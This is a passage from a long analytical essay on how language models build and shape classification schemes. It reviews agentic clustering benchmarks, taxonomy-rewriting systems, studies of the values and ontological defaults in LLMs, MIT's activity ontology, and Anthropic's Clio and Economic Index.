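| GoEmotions (Reddit comments) | 45,446 | 27 | 22 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts) | 18,331 | 20 | 18 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
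| StackExchange (question titles) | 4,156 | 121 | 35 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

The system's average is about 0.56. The strongest earlier method overall, which turns texts into numbers with a language model and groups them by formula, averages 0.38. Löwe and Silcock report this large improvement as a 47% gain, but it comes from runs in which the human scheme had already set the number of categories. When the system chose the number itself, its average was 0.44. It divided the StackExchange titles into 35 categories, while the human scheme has 121, one for each website, although 35 might be plenty for someone who wants an overview.

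On GoEmotions, the system had the best score of any method but was still barely above chance. One reason is that it often found emotions in comments that people had labelled neutral.

Löwe and Silcock also ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without the auditor, investigator and critic, the average fell by only 0.01. The proposers and the synthesizer had already settled most of the scheme before these three agents ran. The later agents mattered more when the first draft was poor. When the proposers' samples were halved, the later agents reduced the total error in the number of categories across the seven benchmarks by 38 points, compared with 5 points normally.

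Removing the lens lowered the average score by 0.05, but this is weak evidence that a lens improves the match. The whole drop comes from CLINC150, where the score fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while the average on the other six benchmarks rose slightly. CLINC150 scores also vary a lot between runs because of the out-of-scope requests. In these tests the system still had a permitted range for the number of categories that was close to the human number, which may have given it much of the same information as the lens.

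The preference for six or seven proposers also rests on the human schemes, because error was measured against the number of categories people had chosen earlier. The total error in the number of categories was 21 with six or seven proposers, 33 with four or five, 50 with two or three, and 58 with eight or nine. Each figure comes from one run per benchmark, and the count for StackExchange alone had a standard deviation of 20 between runs, so the best number of proposers is uncertain.

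### One set of requests, 60 intents or 18 domains

The two MASSIVE benchmarks contain the same 2,974 requests. One human scheme sorts them into 60 intents and separates asking about traffic from asking for directions. The other sorts them into 18 domains and puts both under transport. A programmer fixing the traffic feature needs the intents, while a manager dividing a budget between the transport and music teams would probably prefer the domains.

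Löwe and Silcock gave the system only the requests and a lens, without specifying a number of categories. From the same requests, it produced 57 categories with one lens and 16 with the other, and both schemes were close to the human ones. The lens probably explains nearly all of the difference, because the count usually varied by only two or three between runs. At metered prices, the system cost roughly $35 to $45 per benchmark, so an organization can easily afford to try a second lens before it adopts a scheme.

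BERTopic, an older method that takes no lens, found 67 categories in both runs, presumably the same ones. They scored 0.43 against the intents and 0.27 against the domains, a difference that came only from the human scheme used for comparison. A method by Huang and He was less consistent, producing 172 categories in one run and 476 in the other from the same requests and instructions.

### Where the system and the human labels disagree

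Some disagreements come from mistakes by the people who made the benchmarks. In CLINC150, five requests to change the name on a credit card account have the label for changing a PIN, and three requests about a lost school report card have the label for a lost bank card. The system put these requests under "none", which is more accurate but lowers its score.

Other human labels depend on things the text leaves out. In MASSIVE, "i need a cup of coffee" is grouped with smart-home devices because a smart coffee machine would handle it, but the system filed it under small talk.

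The system's own categories also depend on information outside the texts. Its description of the cooking category includes the statement that "voice assistants route these to a dedicated recipe skill". It separated games from small talk because games have their own "game-engine backend". The requests contain nothing about how an assistant's software is organized, so the model probably drew on its general knowledge. These categories suit the engineers who maintain that software. A researcher who wanted to know how lonely people use voice assistants might well put games and small talk together.

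Small groups can also disappear when categories are merged. The synthesizer had created separate categories for programmers working with three blockchains, Ethereum, EOSIO and Tezos, which matched three StackExchange sites. The EOSIO and Tezos sites had only 19 and 15 titles in the collection, and fewer than half of those named the blockchain. The auditor kept finding too few texts for these two categories, so the investigator recommended merging all three. Löwe and Silcock think the agents were wrong to take a shortage of recognizable titles as evidence that the groups were not real. The merger would not matter to a reader with no interest in blockchains, but half of the merged category is about Ethereum, so a problem that affected every Tezos programmer would barely show in its totals.

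The newsgroup posts led to a different failure. The critic noticed that a category for American politics had become a catch-all, and the investigator recommended splitting it into three. The auditor could not tell two of the new categories apart, so the agents merged them back together. The result, "US politics, law, and policy commentary", holds 1,314 posts and is the second largest category in the scheme. It is partly a catch-all, but all its posts count towards coverage because its name includes a subject.

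### What a match with an older scheme can show

A benchmark reflects the value choices of whoever labelled it. Suppose someone built one from hospital records that covered procedures but left out comforting patients. A system that ignored comfort could get a perfect score, and one that gave comfort its own category would lose points. A high score is good evidence that a system can recover distinctions people once found useful, but a hospital can't use it to judge whether those were the right distinctions or whom they were right for.

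Some evidence suggests that resembling a human scheme has practical benefits. In *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) collected eight taxonomies that software researchers had built by hand for tasks such as classifying errors in AI-written code. They then used two automated methods, with five language models, to build new taxonomies from the same material. Annotators agreed with each other more often when the new taxonomy was structured more like the human one (a correlation of 0.46). The annotators were also language models, so this may not hold for office staff.

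Nakashima and colleagues also had three language models rate the taxonomies from 1 to 5 on twelve criteria, covering how clear the categories are, whether the levels make sense, whether categories overlap and how much of the subject they include. The slower method, TnT-LLM, did as well as the human researchers, with an average difference of 0.02 points. The faster one, CLIMB, scored about a point lower. Two of the human taxonomies had taken 328 hours of work, while TnT-LLM produced its versions in about 2.3 hours.

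None of the twelve criteria concerns who gains or loses. But Nakashima and colleagues insist that a taxonomy's value depends on its purpose and that no single measure can capture it. They also refuse to use coverage as a measure of quality, because some items belong in "other". They acknowledge that categories unlike the human ones might reveal something the original researchers overlooked, but their measures of similarity to the human taxonomies don't count such discoveries.

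### TaxMorph: schemes rewritten to suit a model

Language models can also rewrite a scheme that people already use. In *Hierarchical Text Classification with LLM-Refined Taxonomies*, Golde, Jedema and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to improve three existing taxonomies. Their method, TaxMorph, shows the model the whole taxonomy, and the model returns a new position for each category. The model can rename categories, merge them, move them under other headings or insert new levels. Among other things, they wanted to fix labels such as "Design", which appears under both "Web" and "Fashion", and few people would object to a clearer name there.

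Many of the changes were much more extensive. One model renamed 397 of the 584 categories in a taxonomy of Amazon products. Another model moved 138 of the 145 subfields in a taxonomy of scientific papers to new places in the hierarchy.

Golde and colleagues then trained a small language model to sort texts into the categories of the human taxonomies and the rewritten ones. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both wrong labels and missed ones. The average rose from 0.608 with the human taxonomies to 0.625 with the best set of rewritten ones. The largest gain was for books, from 0.583 to 0.612.

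The rewritten taxonomies consistently improved accuracy across the three collections, but their tidiness doesn't seem to be the reason. When Golde and colleagues tested whether the trained model could match subcategories to the right parent, it did better with the human taxonomies. They conclude that the rewritten taxonomies follow more closely the way models confuse categories when they sort texts, though their evidence for this is indirect.

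An organization would have to weigh such a gain against the disruption. Reorganizing the taxonomy of scientific papers raised F1 by less than two hundredths of a point and moved almost every subfield. A university that counts papers by field would struggle to compare its totals with last year's. TaxMorph keeps a list of old and new positions, which could be used to convert between the two schemes wherever the model has not merged categories. It adapts the scheme to whoever does the sorting, much as the insurance company's data-entry staff had wanted, and does not consult the people who read the results. Golde and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human evaluation of the changes and did not check them for bias.

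### Choices inside the quality measures

When a system revises its categories until they pass a test, the categories depend on the value choices in that test. *TaxCE* (Mukku, Nanda and Pyati, 2026) describes an Amazon system that builds taxonomies of customer feedback and revises them until they are distinct, complete and specific enough. If a taxonomy falls short on all three, the system first reduces overlap, then makes the categories more specific, and adds missing coverage last. That order suits a company that wants to send each complaint to one department, but a customer with an unusual complaint might prefer that the system add missing coverage first.

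The coverage score in TaxCE also counts only the passages that a model first extracts as "actionable". If the model skips a complaint at that stage, the score cannot fall as a result. Mukku and colleagues also let the system add catch-all topics for vague feedback, such as "general product dislike", and these count towards coverage like any other topic.

A reviewer could learn more from TIGA, a system that Limniatis, Schaarmann and colleagues (2026) tested on lists of concepts and products in *Controlled Knowledge Engineering for Taxonomy Induction with Tool-Grounded LLM Agents*. Its agent writes down its own organizing rules, revises them as it works and must give a reason for every change. If it decided to arrange products by material instead of by use, the record should show when and why. But TIGA's reviewing agent checks only that the taxonomy contains the right items and follows the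 rules the first agent wrote. Limniatis and colleagues scored the results by how closely they matched existing taxonomies, including Google's product categories. The recorded reasons would still help someone looking for value choices, although a model's stated reason may not be what produced its decision.

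## Two studies of what language models take for granted when they sort and describe

Two studies published in 2025 examined the defaults language models use when a request doesn't specify a perspective. One gave people and models the same small tasks and compared the results. The other looked at what models assume to exist before they start sorting.

### Thirty everyday tasks

In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 short tasks that someone might give an AI assistant, such as choosing a flight, shortening a news article or picking a hiring committee. They linked each task to one of seven values, such as environmentalism, privacy or community. They then gave the tasks to 100 people in the United States, and 100 times to each of six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet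 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They did not tell the people or the models which value should count.

On all 30 tasks, at least some models differed from the people by more than chance would explain, and on 21 tasks all six models did. At least some models differed from one another on 27 tasks. In one task, a fruit basket cost $50 at a farmers' market and $45 at a chain store. Claude always chose the market, 76% of the people chose it, and the other five models each chose it at most 5% of the time. In another task, all six models always paid $2.50 more for batteries from a shop that does not sell customers' data, compared with 70% of the people.

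These counts show that models and people differ, but they exaggerate how much. The batteries count as a difference even though most people made the same choice as the models. A hundred runs of one model are more like one person answering a hundred times than like a hundred people. The people agreed with each other only slightly (0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), so a model that always gives the same answer could hardly match them. Arunasalam and colleagues conclude that an assistant should follow the values of the particular user instead of copying the average.

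### Ten students in two groups

In the grouping task, a language model had to split ten students into two groups of five for a team-based maths project, given their names and midterm scores. Arunasalam and colleagues linked this task to diversity and measured the gap between the two groups' average scores. The table shows two possible answers.

| Split | One group | Other group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
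| Strongest together | 100, 100, 96, 95, 80 (average 94.2) | 80, 75, 74, 52, 50 (average 66.2) | 28 |
| Evenly mixed | 100, 100, 75, 74, 52 (average 80.2) | 96, 95, 80, 80, 50 (average 80.2) | 0 |

The average gap was 6.2 for the people, 4.6 for GPT-4o, and between 17.2 and 28.0 for each of the other five models. The largest gap these scores allow is 28, so at least one model must have separated the strongest students from the weakest almost every time.

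However, that model may have ignored ability. The first five names on the list are Justin (100), Veronica (96), Ahmed (80), Raj (95) and Jiwon (100), who also have the five best scores, with a tie for fifth place. A model that copied the list in order, five names to a group, would produce the same gap of 28. Shuffling the names would show which explanation is right. Similarly, if someone had already sorted a file of requests by department, an AI agent's categories might reflect the order of the file more than any view about the work.

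It is hard to infer a value even from a deliberate split. A teacher might put the weaker students together to give them more help, or mix the groups so that strong students can explain things to weak ones. If the teams are competing, the reason for an even split may be fairness rather than diversity.

### Coffee before the deadline

In one of the prioritizing tasks, people and models ranked eight emails by urgency, based only on their subject lines. The emails included a project deadline, a Monday meeting, a church fundraiser, a community cleanup and "Quick Coffee Catch-Up Next Week?" Arunasalam and colleagues linked this task to community. None of the people gave the non-work emails high priority, but the models did so at very different rates, ranging from 15% to 100% for the coffee email.

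Models seemed to give community more weight than people did in this task, but less in another task linked to the same value. In that task, people and models chose the five most important of ten achievements to mention when introducing a businessperson at an award ceremony. Among the people, 68% included at least one of the three achievements from outside work, such as volunteering at a homeless shelter, but no model ever did.

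A general attachment to community cannot explain both results. The coffee email was first on the list, which may have raised its ranking. Coffee next week is not urgent, however much one values friendship, so putting it near the top looks more like an assignment error than a value choice. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) warns that the order of presentation, the length of the list and the wording of the request all affect models' rankings. The paper discusses housing for homeless people and emergency triage, where the order of a file could affect who gets help first.

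### A tree without roots

In *Ontologies in Design*, Haghighi, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people who look only for values in AI systems miss a more basic kind of assumption. They call people's different assumptions about what exists "ontologies", after the branch of philosophy that studies what exists. Their main example is a picture of a tree. Choosing its landscape or artistic style involves values, while ontology concerns what counts as part of the tree, which might be a trunk with branches or might also include the roots and the fungi through which it exchanges nutrients with other trees.

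The researchers asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree in four ways: plainly, after saying "I'm from Iran", in Persian, and after saying that everything in the world is connected. They describe the results as "eerily similar", each with an isolated trunk, symmetrical branches and no visible roots. Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *When AI Imagines a Tree* (2025), however, reports that the last prompt did produce roots, and that mentioning Iran produced stereotypical Iranian patterns and a desert. One picture per prompt cannot show how often either result would occur, but in this example mentioning a country changed the decoration without changing the idea of a tree.

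The distinction between values and ontology also applies to work. Whether a hospital should count comforting a patient as well as helping him cough is a question of values. Cody objected to the Iowa scheme partly on ontological grounds, questioning whether nursing consists of separate treatments at all. Similarly, a help desk could count a badge reader that fails every week for a year as 52 problems or as one. A reviewer can often spot a value choice by comparing the categories, but an assumption they all share is harder to notice.

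Haghighi and colleagues also put 14 questions to four chatbots: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Bard. When they asked "What is a human?", some of the answers covered biology, culture and society, but all four treated a human as a separate biological individual. Bard described humans as interconnected beings only after a prompt about non-Western views.

The chatbots also listed Western schools of thought individually, such as humanism and rationalism, but often grouped others under broad headings such as "African ontologies". The international list of diseases has a similar uneven granularity, with few entries for tropical illnesses. There were exceptions, such as Asase Yaa, the Earth Mother of Akan cosmology, whom both Bard and GPT-4 mentioned.

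This is weak evidence about chatbots in general, because each chatbot answered each question only once. Haghighi and colleagues say they wanted to demonstrate a way of asking questions, not carry out a full audit. They also quote the chatbots' accounts of their own training data, which are not reliable evidence of what the data contained.

### What simulated people remember

The same study examined Generative Agents, a program in which a language model controls 25 characters in a simulated world. Each character has a one-paragraph description and a store of memories. The program selects memories by scoring them for relevance, recency and importance, and a language model assigns the importance scores. In its designers' example, eating breakfast in one's room would score low and a breakup would score high.

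Haghighi and colleagues ask who made the program's design choices. They point out that it leaves out dreams, which matter in many cultures, and that the paragraph defining a character never changes, even though she may remember an event such as her stove catching fire. They also object that the program treats memory as individual, although families and communities remember things together.

An AI agent that used similar scores to summarize a hospital's work might leave out much of it. Checking the resuscitation cart would probably score low because it is routine, even though a patient could die if staff missed a check.

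Haghighi and colleagues read the program's code but did not build an alternative to compare it with, so their study is better evidence of how the program works than of what difference its assumptions make. They also say that such a design makes other ideas of humanness "unthinkable", which seems too strong for the underlying models, since Bard produced another idea when asked. But when an agent sorts fifty thousand requests overnight, nobody is there to ask it for other ideas.

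### Where a default comes from

A model's default categories could come from at least three places:

- Training text. Models first learn from a huge body of writing, and may pick up the groupings that are common in it.
- Later training. Developers then train the model on example answers, and usually also on comparisons that show which of two answers is preferable.
- The request. Its wording, its examples and the order of its items may all suggest a way of sorting.

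Neither 2025 study can separate the first two, because both tested only finished chatbots. Researchers can do so with open models, which they can test before and after later training.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, took a model that had learned only from text and trained it to answer requests for metaphors, using examples on unrelated topics. For four of the five topics tested, the model had a default image that was not in those examples, which suggests that the default came from the original text. Adding one example with the default image made that image much more common. Adding one unlikely example, such as "Time is a sandwich", had no such effect, and the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. But five to seven copies of an unlikely example could change the result, so later training can introduce a new default with enough repetition.

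*The Alignment Tax* (2026) points to later training as the cause instead. It had two versions of one model answer each of 200 questions ten times. The version trained only on text gave about nine distinct answers per question, and the finished version gave fewer than four. The two studies' findings can be reconciled. The second study counted answers as distinct when their wording differed enough, so some of the text-only version's variety may have been in phrasing. A preference learned from text may also stay hidden until later training brings it out.

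Later training can change a model's opinions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers reflecting the majority views of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mixed in eleven proportions. On questions where the parties disagreed, one model's share of Democratic answers ranged from 0% to 99% depending on the mixture. The models usually leaned further than the training data towards whichever group supplied more of the answers. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that training on example answers largely fixed a model's stances, and that training on comparisons afterwards changed them little.

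*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to sorting than opinions are. It asked 77 models which of two objects, such as lions, banjos or cars, was more like a third. Models further trained to follow instructions grouped the objects more as people do. Training text probably matters too. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), a study of Italian categories, found that models did almost perfectly on animals and vehicles but poorly on hobbies and stationery. It attributes this pattern to the kind of factual knowledge people learn from texts. Much of what office staff know about their work may be more like knowledge of stationery than knowledge of animals.

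Of the three, an ordinary office can test only the request. Arunasalam and colleagues found that rephrasing a prompt usually changed little, but reordering multiple-choice options changed all six models' choices substantially. Stating that a restaurant was in Japan lowered the tip only slightly, although tipping there is considered rude. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) reports that research agents given a vague question may answer a different one, usually without indicating that anything was missing.

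If a model's categories stay the same after both rewording and reordering, they probably come from its training, though this test cannot show which part. The office can ask for different categories whichever part is responsible. The source matters more to developers, who need to know whether changing the later training would be enough to change them.

### From ten students to a taxonomy of work

Splitting ten students once is a much smaller task than building a taxonomy of fifty thousand requests. Larger systems can check their own drafts, and agentic clustering gives several agents different instructions, which may reduce the effect of list order. But the agents can still share a default. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) built a taxonomy of AI reasoning five times and got almost the same themes each time. Nakashima and colleagues found that stability depends on the method, with CLIMB's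 taxonomies varying less in structure between runs than TnT-LLM's. Stable categories are useful to an office, but they can still contain hidden assumptions, since a strong default would also produce the same result every time.

Researchers in the United States drew up the seven values, which are themselves a classification scheme. One task asks where to cut $200 from a monthly budget that includes donations to a church and an animal rescue. The researchers linked this task to financial priorities, but it would fit just as well under community. Moving it would not affect the finding that models and people answered differently, but it could change conclusions about which values the models favour.

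Newer models may also behave differently. The six models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 30 tasks on 2026 models. Within the study, newer versions were no closer to people. GPT-3.5 was statistically indistinguishable from people on four tasks, GPT-4o on two, Llama 2 on four and Llama 3.1 on one.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) is the closest follow-up on assumptions about the world. It reports how eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered two questionnaires. The models agreed on about half of the 119 positions in one questionnaire, such as that people are interdependent. They split on others, such as collectivism, which only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B endorsed.

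The other questionnaire asked, among other things, whether the world is alive and has intentions or is merely mechanical. On average, the models rated it as less alive than people do. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also compared two versions of an older model, Llama 3.1 70B. On this scale, the version trained only on text fell within the human range and the version with later training fell below it, so later training seems to have changed an assumption about what exists as well as opinions. Telling models that they were tax accountants also shifted their answers towards accepting hierarchical authority. But these are answers to direct questions, and a model whose answers favour interdependence may still sort a year of badge-reader failures into 52 separate problems.

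## Two maps of work built with language models: MIT's activity ontology and Anthropic's Clio

Language models have also helped researchers map work across a whole economy. A group at MIT started from official job descriptions and published its map in 2026. Anthropic started from what people ask its Claude models to do, using Clio, a system from 2024. In both projects, people decided what the map was for and models did much of the sorting.

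### From job descriptions to atomic activities

In computing, an ontology is a formal list of the kinds of things in a field and how they relate to each other. In *Where can AI be used?*, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) built an ontology of work to predict which activities AI can help with. They built it from 20,950 O*NET statements, consisting of tasks and the broader headings that summarize them, so it has the same gaps as O*NET.

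A single O*NET statement often covers several activities, so a language model split the statements into verb-object pairs, which Cai and colleagues call atomic activities. For example, it split "Acquire, distribute, and store supplies" into acquiring supplies, distributing them and storing them. The model produced 40,825 pairs, of which 15,989 were distinct.

The researchers then grouped the activities by the meaning of their verbs. They used WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning and lists "walk" and "run" as kinds of "move". This gave 60 families of verbs, which went under three headings: "Think" for acting on information, "Do" for acting on physical objects, and "Interact" for dealing with people, organizations or other activities. The table shows who made each decision.

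| Decision | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| How to split each statement | Made the split | Chose the verb-and-object format |
| What each verb means | Picked a WordNet definition, which a second model checked | Revised the definitions that failed the check |
| The top levels | Sorted the 60 families under the three headings | Chose the headings, revised the sorting, and added "Create", "Modify", "Transfer" and "Store" as a second level |
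| Where to put 644 verb meanings missing from the first draft | Suggested a place | Reviewed and edited the suggestions |
| What to do about 615 clashes between verb and object, such as cutting a video under physical cutting | Recommended whether to move the activity | Accepted or changed the recommendations |

Earlier attempts with models alone had produced hierarchies that were not consistent enough, and sorting everything by hand would have taken too long. Cai and colleagues also wanted a fixed scheme because a model may return different categories each time, which would prevent comparing results from one year to the next.

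The first draft included only verb meanings that occur more than ten times in O*NET's statements. The model could later propose new categories for rarer meanings, but by then the common ones had determined the overall structure. An occupation with a million workers may have no more statements than one with a thousand, so a verb can be rare in O*NET even if many people spend their days doing what it describes.

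### Dressing a patient

Suppose a care assistant's job description includes this invented statement, written in O*NET's style: "Bathe and dress patients, and report changes in their condition." The MIT method would split it into bathing patients, dressing patients and reporting changes.

Splitting the statement reveals differences that a single score would hide. For example, a program that turns spoken notes into a report could help with the third activity but not the other two. Splitting it also lets researchers compare reporting in a care home with reporting in other jobs. The editors put dressing patients under "Dress (clothes)", which they kept separate from dressing a wound and dressing meat.

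The connection between the three activities is lost. As in the nursing example, bathing a patient is also a chance to notice changes in his condition. The assistant may also let him do up his own buttons, slowly, because he needs the practice. Each activity stays linked to the original statement, so a reader can look it up, but the forecasts don't account for these connections. Cai and colleagues recognize this gap. They say that perhaps the most urgent next step is to describe the parts of activities more fully, and then the dependencies between those parts.

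Merging synonyms can also lose information. Cai and colleagues give "administer drug" and "dispense drug" as an example of different words with the same meaning. In a hospital, a pharmacist usually dispenses the drug and a nurse administers it, which gives the nurse a chance to catch the pharmacist's mistake. A scheme that treats the two tasks as one activity would make the second person look redundant.

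### How a forecast passes from parent to child

Inheritance is the rule that whatever holds for a general activity also holds for its more specific kinds, unless someone enters an exception. To apply it to AI, Cai and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to match 13,275 AI programs from an online catalogue to the activities they mainly help with. They then counted the programs matched to each activity or to any of its more specific kinds, and took a high count as a rough sign that AI suits the activity. If many programs help with writing, writing reports and writing emails inherit a favourable forecast, even if the catalogue has no program for either. Someone might enter an exception for writing deeply personal love letters.

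If an activity is misclassified, it inherits a forecast meant for other work. WordNet lists typing as a kind of writing, so data-entry clerks would have inherited the forecast for authors. The editors moved typing to the physical activities because it is a physical action, and people can type numbers or random characters. The catalogue lists only software, and none of its programs count towards physical activities. The forecast for typing may now be too low, because a program can enter data without a keyboard.

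Such mistakes are hard to notice because of how the researchers interpret gaps. When an activity has no programs but its parent has many, they suggest that the technology is not good enough yet, that such programs would not be profitable, or that nobody has thought of them. Under each explanation, the gap is an opportunity for somebody. They don't list the possibility that the activity may have little in common with its parent.

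"Dress (clothes)" shows how this could go wrong. Its entries include shop mannequins, children, cadavers and patients who cannot dress themselves. Cai and colleagues imagine a robot with the physical and social skills to dress a person, and the list would help its maker identify customers and risks. But if the first successful robot could dress only mannequins, its success would still count as evidence that robots can dress patients, unless an editor entered an exception. Every care home without one would then look like an untapped market.

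Other placements are value choices. O*NET puts "Disassemble equipment to inspect for deficiencies" under handling objects, away from most other inspections. Cai and colleagues find this surprising and group all inspections together, which suits someone who wants to know what a camera with image recognition could do. A firm hiring a mechanic would probably prefer O*NET's placement, because it needs the mechanic mainly to take equipment apart.

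The choice of what to count also matters. The researchers placed 20.8 million robots on the map, 89% of them under "Do", largely because more than three quarters of the robots clean floors. But "Do" accounts for only 12% of the estimated market value of all AI, software and robots together. The robot figures leave out military robots because the industry federation that collects the data supports only peaceful uses of robotics, an unusually open declaration of a value choice.

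Seven of the researchers checked GPT-5.1's matching on 30 programs and judged about 81% of its choices to be at least as good as their own. This check can find assignment errors, but nobody has yet tested whether the inherited forecasts come true.

### From a conversation to a named category

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude without having people read them. One of their examples comes from WildChat, a public collection of AI chats. Someone asks for a social media caption for a video about why small businesses should use video marketing. Clio processes the request in four steps:

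1. A small model answers a set question about the conversation, such as what the user wants, in one or two sentences without names.
2. Another program turns each answer into 768 numbers that represent its meaning, and a formula groups answers whose numbers are close together.
3. A larger model reads 50 answers from a group and 50 similar ones from outside it, then names the group. The caption request lands in "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics".
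4. The larger model proposes broader categories, removes duplicates and assigns each group to one of them, repeating this until the top level is short enough to browse. The captions end up under "Develop digital marketing strategies and content for diverse business needs".

As in agentic clustering, people choose the lens and roughly how many groups there should be. The lens here is the question asked in the first step.

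Clio's tree has no "other" category. The formula puts every answer in some group, and in the fourth step the model must choose a parent for every group, however poor the fit. The tree for WildChat instead has a top-level category named "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", which contains both a question about metaphysics and one about using less computing power to train a language model.

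Anthropic wanted to detect misuse, so it also told the model, in the instructions for naming categories, that those which clearly describe harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred". Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that descriptions sometimes overstate safety problems, partly for this reason. A preference that made sense for a safety team has therefore affected results that other researchers use for other purposes.

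### Minimum sizes and the people they hide

Clio drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, which helps keep private matters out of the results. Tamkin and colleagues consider even a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff too small to identify.

The same rule hides small groups from anyone who might want to help them. Suppose the minimum is 50 accounts, and 40 care assistants ask Claude to help write handover notes for the night staff. If Clio puts their requests in a separate group, it deletes that group. If it puts them in a group of 3,000 people writing workplace notes, they count towards the total, but the group's name will probably not mention care. A reader could not tell whether care assistants have no use for Claude or are too few to appear.

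Tamkin and colleagues list this loss of detail among Clio's limitations. But Anthropic does not apply the minimums when it uses Clio to look for abuse, so small groups remain visible there, and a few authorized employees can trace the results to individual accounts. The minimums therefore protect users more from researchers and the public than from the company's safety staff.

Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from results that Anthropic was about to publish. They failed, but they did link one group to a popular open-source program, and Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users "substantially". Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) point out in *CLIOPATRA* that neither minimum sizes nor Clio's other safeguards formally guarantee privacy. Higher minimums will remove more small groups, while the gain in privacy is hard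 to measure. Erring on the side of privacy still seems right when people have typed in their medical or money troubles, provided that nobody assumes a group missing from the results has no needs.

### What 94% accuracy measures

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages. They wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning and investment, and had Claude generate narrower topics and whole conversations for each. Clio summarized and grouped the conversations as usual, but for the top level the researchers gave it their 20 categories and had it match each group to one. It assigned 94% of the conversations to the category they came from, compared with 5% for random guessing.

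This is good evidence that Clio preserves most of a conversation's subject. As with the benchmarks for agentic clustering, it is not evidence that the categories were right, because the researchers used the same 20 categories to create the conversations and to mark the answers. Claude also wrote the conversations that Claude then sorted, and it wrote each one to fit a topic, which real users do not do.

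The results were less tidy when Clio generated the top-level categories itself. It put some discussions of books under global issues in politics, culture and society. It put many questions about geopolitics in a category that also covered fixing technology, which Tamkin and colleagues call technically correct but not a single subject. They also had people review 5,904 assignments of conversations to groups. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there. Like the 94% figure, this measures assignment errors.

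### The Economic Index

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for, uses O*NET's tasks as its main categories instead of generating them with Clio. For the first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) matched one million conversations to these tasks. Because a list of nearly 20,000 tasks is unwieldy, they used Clio to arrange the tasks in a tree, and a model worked down the branches to find the best match for each conversation. If the model chose a wrong branch near the top, it could not reach the right task.

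Tasks from computing and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of the conversations. About 36% of occupations showed some use of Claude in at least a quarter of their tasks, and about 4% in at least three quarters.

A task counted only if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. This can make small occupations look untouched by AI. Suppose the sample contains one conversation for every 100 workers in an occupation, all about the same task. An occupation with 100,000 workers would pass with 1,000 conversations, while one with 1,000 workers would fail with ten, even though workers in both use Claude at the same rate.

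Handa and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. O*NET's task descriptions are fixed, so they cannot capture entirely new tasks. A question about nutrition may count as a dietitian's task even if it comes from someone planning dinner. The conversations do not show what people did with Claude's answers, and they come from one company's product and exclude its business customers.

The 2026 editions address some of these limits, mostly by measuring more about each conversation. In January, Anthropic (2026) added measures of how complex a task is, how much Claude decides for itself, whether the task succeeds, and whether the purpose is work, education or personal. The measure of purpose should separate the dietitian from the person planning dinner. But Claude produces these measures by answering set questions about each conversation, so they depend on its judgement too. The next edition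 reported that usage was becoming less concentrated. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on Claude.ai in February, down from 24% three months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) describes larger changes. Anthropic now samples conversations every day, whereas each earlier edition drew on a single week. It reports chats and sessions in Cowork, a product for longer tasks, separately from the requests that other software sends to Claude. It also sorts conversations by what Claude produced, using more than 30 types such as explanations, documents and recipes. The type of output does not show what it was for, since 42% of the conversations that produced translations were for work and 44% were personal.

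The June edition also linked a survey of about 9,700 users to their sessions. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for things other than managing, and many respondents named judgement and management as abilities that AI lacks. Someone who saw only the task counts might conclude that managers hardly use Claude.

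Respondents also thought AI could do more of their work than Anthropic's measure of observed use suggests. Tasks missing from O*NET could explain this gap. It could also arise because the survey reached people who use AI more than most, or because people don't use AI for everything it could do for them. Anthropic calls the classification of Claude's work a "moving target".

### Who can find and correct a mistake

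The MIT researchers want their map to last, so that forecasts from different years refer to the same activities. Their editing platform records who changed each entry, lets editors comment on it and saves fixed versions for other studies. Only authorized accounts can make changes. A care assistant who could only view the platform would see that dressing patients shares a heading with dressing mannequins, but she could not move it. Cai and colleagues suggest involving larger communities of contributors in future. It would be best to do this before the map becomes as hard to change as the disease list.

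Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, creates new categories on each run, with little human editing. A bad category may therefore disappear in the next run, but it is much harder to detect. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI-evaluation non-profit METR, each put their own questions to about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations.

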